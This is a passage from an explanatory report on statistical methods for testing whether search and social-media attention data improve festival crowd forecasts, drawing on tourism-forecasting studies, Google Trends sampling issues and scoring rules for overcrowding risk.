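The last two models in the stepwise comparison are also hard to compare because they are *nested*, meaning that the model with attention becomes the baseline when the coefficient on attention is zero. If attention is useless, the two models' forecasts become almost identical as the training data grow. The average difference and its standard error then both shrink towards zero, so the usual thresholds no longer apply to their ratio. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) notes that this affects all existing tests that compare the errors of nested models refitted on a growing period.

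If a signal is useless, the larger model still has to estimate a coefficient for it, which usually makes forecasts slightly worse when data are limited. The ordinary test can therefore miss a weak but real signal. Statisticians have calculated special thresholds for nested models. Another option is the Giacomini–White test, one of several that *Forecasting* (2020) reviews. It compares forecasting methods as people use them, including their estimation errors, and works for nested models if each refit uses a fixed number of recent days.

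#### Many signals and many downloads

A forecaster who tests 30 useless signals at the 5% level has about a 79% chance of finding at least one that looks significant, assuming the tests are independent. *Forecasting* describes tests by White and Hansen that compare the best of many models with a benchmark and account for how many models were tried. A simpler precaution is to choose one signal using early events and test it once on later ones.

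Google's sampling also makes its search data vary by chance. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, downloaded data on searches for "GDP Growth" in Brazil three times, with the same settings and dates. The correlations between the downloads ranged from 0.50 to 0.56. The average of seven downloads had a correlation of 0.92 with the average of seven others.

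They then estimated daily cases of severe respiratory illness in Brazil with eight downloads of search data for the same terms. The root mean squared error was 901 with the best download, 1,341 with the worst and 889 with the average of all eight. A researcher with only one download could easily judge searches to be much more or less useful than they are.

People probably search for a festival's name less often than for pandemic terms, so the search data could vary more between downloads. The organiser can repeat the last step of the comparison with several downloads. But Djorno and colleagues note that Google returns the same sample for 24 hours, so someone forecasting in real time needs eight days to collect eight different samples.

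### Ranges and the chance of exceeding a limit

For safety, the chance of overcrowding is more useful than the expected crowd size. Suppose a riverbank can safely hold 50,000 people and two models both forecast 45,000, with normally distributed errors. The chance of exceeding the limit is 0.6% if the errors have a standard deviation of 2,000, as in the first model, and 27% if they have a standard deviation of 8,000, as in the second. Police could reasonably close a road at 27% but not at 0.6%.

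Forecasters can estimate this *exceedance probability* from the errors in the rolling test. A crowd at the 50,000 limit would be 11% above the forecast. If attendance was more than 11% above the forecast on three of 20 past event days, the chance of exceeding the limit is roughly 15%. The errors have to come from event days, since errors from ordinary days would make the range far too narrow.

The last step of the comparison should also test whether attention improves these probabilities. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the crowd exceeded the limit and 0 if it didn't. If the crowd exceeded the limit at four of 20 events, a baseline that always gives a 20% chance scores 0.16.

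Suppose that a model with attention gives five of the events a 60% chance of exceeding the limit, and three of them do. It gives the other 15 a 7% chance, and one of them does. Its score is about 0.11, a third lower. Attention has helped to identify the dangerous evenings, even if the average error in predicted attendance has barely changed.

Upper limits need a score that treats a crowd above the limit as worse than one below it. For a limit that attendance should exceed only 5% of the time, the *pinball loss* is:

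0.95 · (visitors − limit) if more people come than the limit

0.05 · (limit − visitors) if fewer come

With a limit of 55,000, a crowd of 60,000 scores 4,750 and a crowd of 50,000 scores 250. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster can't do well just by publishing an enormous limit every time.

Forecasts of rare, unsafe crowds are even harder to test than average errors. If attendance exceeded the safe capacity at only one of 20 events, the comparison depends on that event. The Diebold–Mariano test can also give a significant result in favour of the worse forecast. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) examines this type of error for forecasts of extreme financial losses.

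### What reviews of tourism forecasting add

Few festivals can determine on their own whether attention data improve a forecast, so evidence from tourism could help show how much gain to expect. *Tourism and Hospitality Forecasting With Big Data* (2025), a systematic review, states that big data significantly improves accuracy. The earlier *Review of Tourism Forecasting Research With Internet Data*, which covers 2012 to 2019, found that search data were the most widely used kind. Both abstracts are optimistic, but neither gives an average gain.

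Mikulić and Baumgärtner (2025), in *Google Trends and Baidu index data in tourism demand forecasting*, are more critical. They assessed recent studies in leading tourism journals to identify recurring problems and recommend better practice. *A meta-analysis of international tourism demand forecasting and implications for practice* does statistically pool results from 65 studies published between 1980 and 2011. It found that accuracy depended on factors including data frequency, sample size and period, but it predates most research with search data.

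A single average across studies would mix very different comparisons. At Mount Longhu, Tian and colleagues found that their model with online data had 34% to 47% less error, depending on the measure, than time-series models without such data. In Hong Kong, where the baseline already included event counts, adding likes reduced the best model's error by 5.8%.

In the Spanish study, both the baseline and the horizon affect the result. The table gives the MAE on a logarithmic scale for forecasts of monthly overnight stays.

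| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value repeated | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| Autoregression | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0.065 | 0.082 |
| Autoregression with searches | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.094 |

The last row shows the model that Cebrian and Domenech considered the best of their four with search data. Its error was 44% higher than the autoregression's one month ahead and 11% higher six months ahead. Repeating the latest value was more accurate than either model at every horizon. Yet adding the searches had improved the fit to past data, raising the adjusted R-squared from 0.50 to 0.55, so a researcher who looked only at the fit would have recommended using them.

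Other monthly studies suggest that searches do relatively better at longer horizons. Cebrian and Domenech cite a study of hotel registrations in Puerto Rico in which the model with searches was more accurate than the others only at horizons of six months or more. Past values are less informative about months further ahead, so searches can improve those forecasts more, provided that people plan that far ahead.

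Gains in accuracy from search data may also be temporary. *Can internet searches forecast tourism inflows?* compared models of arrivals in Spain from Germany, the UK and France. Adding search data reduced the mean squared error by 42% up to 2012 (about 24% in root mean squared error), but the models with searches did worse in the following years. Google Flu Trends failed in a similar way. An average over old studies could therefore overstate how much searches improve forecasts now.

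Data preparation also affects whether searches improve a forecast. Djorno and colleagues found that adding raw search data made forecasts of US flu hospitalisations less accurate. After they grouped related terms, smoothed the series and removed trends, searches improved accuracy by 58% nationally and 24% at state level. A negative result with a raw index therefore doesn't rule out a gain from better-prepared data. The quality of the index can also fall. In their dataset, the number of zeros rose by 40% at the start of 2024.

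#### Missing null results

It is hard to tell how many failed attempts remain unpublished. Journals have published some negative results, including the Spanish study and the comparison of 74 countries in 2020. In that comparison, Yang and colleagues found that the usefulness of searches was related to the severity of the pandemic, the importance of inbound tourism and whether a country was an island.

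Published gains in forecast accuracy may be too high on average. Researchers can choose among many search terms, lags and models, and Medeiros and Pires show that even the day the search data are downloaded can change the result. If 100 teams tested useless signals and only the five with a significant gain published, every published study would report a gain. To measure the bias, reviewers would need all the comparisons that each team ran, not just the best one.

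#### From monthly tourism to daily crowds

Tourism research is more useful for learning how to test a signal than for estimating how much it will improve a festival forecast. Monthly studies often use searches in place of official figures that haven't been published yet, whereas a festival organiser may have each day's gate count by the next morning. Foreign tourists may also plan much further ahead than local visitors.

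Monthly totals also hide the daily errors that cause trouble at events. If a model forecasts 10,000 people too many for one Saturday and 10,000 too few for the next, the errors cancel out in the monthly total, but the railway still runs empty trains on the first Saturday and leaves passengers on the platform on the second.
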